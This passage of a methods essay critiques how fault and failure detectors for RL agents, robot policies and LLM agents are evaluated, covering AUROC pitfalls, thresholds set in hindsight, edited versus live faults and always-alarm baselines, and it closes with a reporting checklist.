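A detector's average delay should also be compared with that of random alarms. If a detector raised alarms at random on 1% of steps, its first alarm would come an average of 96 steps after the fault, counting each miss as 334 steps. Seven of the eight detectors in the benchmark have a longer average delay. They aren't necessarily worse than random alarms, because they may raise far fewer false alarms and their averages include faults they can hardly detect. But the paper's tables don't give the share of normal steps or flights on which each detector raises an alarm at its own threshold, although the software records it.

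The stuck engine is another case where a detector can have a high AUROC and still make an unusable alarm. The density detector reached 0.919, but a threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps would also flag 51% of normal ones. To see how this can happen, suppose 90% of faulty steps score higher than every normal step, and the other 10% have scores just like normal ones. The AUROC is then 0.95. A threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps has to catch half of those that look normal, so it also flags half of all normal steps.

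Catching 95% of steps is also more than an operator usually needs. Just after an engine sticks, the lander is still in a familiar place, so the early steps should look normal. A detector that misses the first 30 steps and then gives one clear alarm may be perfectly adequate. At its own threshold, the density detector raised its first alarm after an average of 45 steps. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is therefore a useful warning against trusting AUROC, but it can make a detector of lasting faults look worse than it is. (A useless detector has a rate of about 95% by this measure, not 50%, so the 87.6% for the main-engine fault is close to worthless.)

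### Recorded faults and live faults

Mittag and colleagues created the first five faults in the table by editing recordings of normal flights and introduced the other four while the lander was flying.

Editing a recording is easy and isolates the fault, because the original and edited flights are otherwise identical. But the policy never reacts to the added fault, so the fault can be easier or harder to detect than a live one. If the tilt reading really became noisy, the policy would fire its engines at the wrong moments and the lander would wander. In an edited recording, the lander still flies normally, and each action suits the true reading instead of the noisy one recorded beside it. A detector that checks whether actions fit the readings would therefore find a mismatch that a live fault might never produce. A detector that looks for unusual positions would find nothing, because the edited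 recording lacks the wandering that a live fault would cause.

Editing recorded actions to imitate a stuck engine would make no sense, because the recording would still show the lander touching down gently with an engine it can't control. In a live simulation, the stuck engine repeats an old command and the lander goes off course.

Live faults pose a different problem, because a fault's consequences can be much easier to detect than its onset. Each pair compares a faulty flight with a normal one at the same time steps, but the two landers may eventually be in entirely different places. Suppose a detector fails to react for 100 steps, then perfectly recognises that the lander is far off course for the remaining 234. Its AUROC would be 0.85, even though its first alarm might come far too late. Also reporting the AUROC for the first 20 or 50 faulty steps would show how much of a good result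 comes from detecting the later consequences.

### Thresholds chosen in hindsight

The false-positive rates at 95% detection use a separate threshold for each faulty test flight, set from that flight's own data. No operator could set a threshold that way. The best-case F1 scores in Polynomaly have the same problem.

A useless detector can look good if researchers use the test results to choose its threshold. Suppose it scores episodes at random, and the test has ten normal and ten faulty episodes. If the researchers pick the threshold with the largest gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates, that gap will average 23 percentage points, although the real gap is zero. The average will be 17 points with 20 episodes of each kind and about 8 with 100.

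Using some faulty cases to set a threshold is legitimate if the test uses different cases. But a threshold tuned on labelled images, like that of Santhanam and colleagues, may still depend on the kinds of abnormal image among them, so a fair test also needs other kinds.

Choosing which results to report also introduces hindsight, as with the best-case AUROCs from Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro. Their tests also excluded changes that the agent could cope with. This makes sense for measuring which failures a detector catches, but the tests then can't measure how many false alarms harmless changes would cause.

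### Faults the detector has not met before

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) gives an example of how much a detector's results can depend on the fault used to develop it. OpenVLA is a large pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It learned from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but the same problem applies to any detector that learns from failures.

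The researchers ran the model on five simulated tasks, with 100 episodes under each condition. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut its successes from 57 to 17. They recorded the network's activations at every step and trained a logistic probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure. In a second set of runs with the black rectangle, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972 for the last 15 steps. When they shifted the camera image around instead of covering part of it, without retraining the probe, the AUROC dropped to 0.689.

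A simpler monitor measures how far the activations lie along the line from the average successful episode to the average failed one. Its AUROC was 0.654 with the black rectangle and 0.635 with the shifting image. The logistic probe's lead over this monitor shrank from 0.318 to 0.054, so most of the advantage of training the probe step by step was specific to the original test.

Even the 0.972 doesn't come from truly new episodes, because the second set of runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the first. The probe could therefore have learned features of those particular scenes. Mahato and Ren acknowledge this and claim only that the activations separate the two groups of steps in hindsight. A third change, to the image's colours, caused no failures, so there was nothing for the probe to detect.

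The probe also raised an average of 3.32 warnings per episode when the images were unaltered. Much of this is due to the threshold, which Mahato and Ren set at the 95th percentile of the step scores from those same episodes, so 5% of steps had to exceed it however good the probe was. A warning began after two high scores in a row. Some of the warnings may also have been correct, because the model failed 43 of its 100 episodes even with unaltered images. A proper estimate of false alarms would need new episodes and separate counts of warnings in successful and failed ones.

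### When alarms change the data

Once an alarm makes the robot do something, the rest of the episode is no longer the one the detector would otherwise have scored. Mahato and Ren tried three simple responses to a warning: sending a dummy action, repeating the last action, and ending the episode. These are the AUROCs with the black rectangle:

| Response to a warning | Logistic probe | Simpler monitor |
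|---|---|---|
| None | 0.972 | 0.654 |
| Send a dummy action | 0.815 | 0.612 |
| Repeat the last action | 0.740 | 0.610 |
| End the episode | 0.731 | 0.731 |

Ending the episode at a warning lowered the AUROC of the better monitor and raised that of the worse one, making the two equal, although neither monitor had changed. Stopping removes all the later steps, including many that would have been easy or hard to classify, and changes which steps count as the last ones before a failure. The researchers rightly warn against comparing these figures with the passive result.

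Warning times can mislead in the same way. When warnings triggered a dummy action, the probe's average lead time before a failure was 182 steps. But the probe had learned to recognise only the last 20 steps before a failure, and it was now raising about ten warnings per episode, so many of the early warnings may have been false alarms in episodes that happened to fail later.

To measure detection, a designer should record the alarms without acting on them. To find out whether acting on them helps, the designer needs a separate test that compares final outcomes, such as the share of successful episodes. That test should include a control in which the robot responds just as often but at random moments. In Santhanam and colleagues' experiments, random restarts would show how much of the improvement came from the detector and how much from trying again.

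### Always raising the alarm

A high F1 or high precision may only reflect a large share of faulty test cases, as the Polynomaly results showed for F1. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for agents that use language models to write code, browse the web or serve customers. The monitor learns from recorded runs which kinds of action can follow which. During a new run, it raises an alarm when the agent loops too much or meets other conditions learned from earlier runs.

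On SWE-agent, a program that tries to fix software bugs, the monitor had a precision of 85.9%, a true-positive rate of 95.5% and an F1 of 0.904 per run. Its alarms came, on average, about a third of the way through a run. But 84.3% of the test runs failed, so a rule that always raised the alarm would have a precision of 84.3% and a higher F1, 0.914. This comparison is in the paper, and the appendix lists the monitor's lift (its precision divided by the share of runs that fail) as 1.02. Runs with an alarm were therefore only 2% more likely to fail than runs overall.

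We can use the published precision, true-positive rate and lift to work out how the monitor treated successful runs:

| Agent task | Precision | F1 | F1 from always raising the alarm | Lift | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 0.859 | 0.904 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 96% | 84% |
| Airline service | 0.760 | 0.776 | 0.75 | 1.27 | 79% | 37% |
| Retail service | 0.310 | 0.409 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 60% | 65% |
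| SWE-smith (synthetic coding tasks) | 0.160 | 0.276 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

The monitor was clearly useful only on the airline task, even though its F1 was not highest there. On the retail task it flagged successful runs slightly more often than failed ones, and on SWE-smith it flagged every run. Cho and colleagues also report that stopping SWE-agent at each alarm would save 68% of the remaining computation. But this would also stop about 53 of the 63 successful runs.

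The features do contain information about failure, but the setting with the highest F1 uses almost none of it. When set to raise the alarm only for the most extreme circling, the monitor flagged 11.3% of failed SWE-agent runs, about 38, and no successful ones. Picking 38 runs at random would avoid every successful run only about once in 1,000 tries.

The lander benchmark needs the same precaution. In a faulty flight, 334 of the 500 steps come after the fault begins, so a detector that raises an alarm at every step has a per-step F1 of 0.80.

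### What to report

A reader can judge a detector much more easily if the test report includes the following:

- The number of separate episodes behind each result, whether each rate is per step or per episode, and a confidence interval calculated by resampling whole episodes.
- The rule and the data that set the threshold, with confirmation that the designer fixed it before scoring the test episodes.
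- False alarms at that threshold on new normal episodes, and on episodes with harmless changes.
- A comparison of normal and faulty scores from the same part of the episode, plus the AUROC when normal episodes get an imaginary fault.
- Results for each fault and each severity, in physical units where possible, with the drop in return that each one causes.
- The share of faulty episodes caught, and the delay for those episodes alone, compared with random alarms at the same false-alarm rate.
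- Whether the researchers edited the faults into recordings or introduced them live, and whether the record contains the commanded or the executed actions.
- The faults used during development, and separate results for kinds of fault that played no part in it.
- Precision and F1 next to the figures for always raising the alarm, with precision recalculated for the share of faults expected in operation.
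- If alarms trigger a response, the results with the response switched off, and the final outcomes with it switched on.

### Limits of the lander benchmark

OOD-RL-Bench does well on several of these points. It reports each fault separately, matches the scores by time, checks for drift on normal flights, and states which faults are live. It also publishes the code, the policy and the full results, so others can calculate what its tables leave out.

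The results come from one simple environment and one trained policy. Because every fault begins at the same step, the benchmark doesn't test faults present from the start or faults that begin just before landing. Every step after the fault begins counts as faulty, even if the fault does no harm. The paper doesn't report how much each fault lowers the return, so a reader can't tell which missed faults would matter. None of the nine faults involves an attacker, a hostile opponent or an altered policy.

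Twenty flights per fault is also a small sample. The thousands of steps they contain don't help much, because steps from the same flight are similar. A detector that caught all 20 flights could still have a true detection rate as low as 86%, and it would have to catch all of 59 flights to support a claim of 95%. The paper's main tables have no confidence intervals, but the drift check gives an idea of how wide they would be. In that check, CUSUM's AUROC on normal flights was 0.637, with a 95% interval from 0.528 to 0.738. Small differences between detectors, such as 0.927 versus 0.899, may be due to chance.

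The benchmark's version of PEDM also has its own scoring rule, which keeps only the smallest error among the next states it samples. A single sample that happens to fall near the actual next state is therefore enough to produce a low score. This happens more often where the model predicts a lot of noise, so faults are harder to detect there. A version that averaged the errors might rank differently. Mittag and colleagues present the lander results as a worked example of what the software can do, not as a general ranking of detectors.
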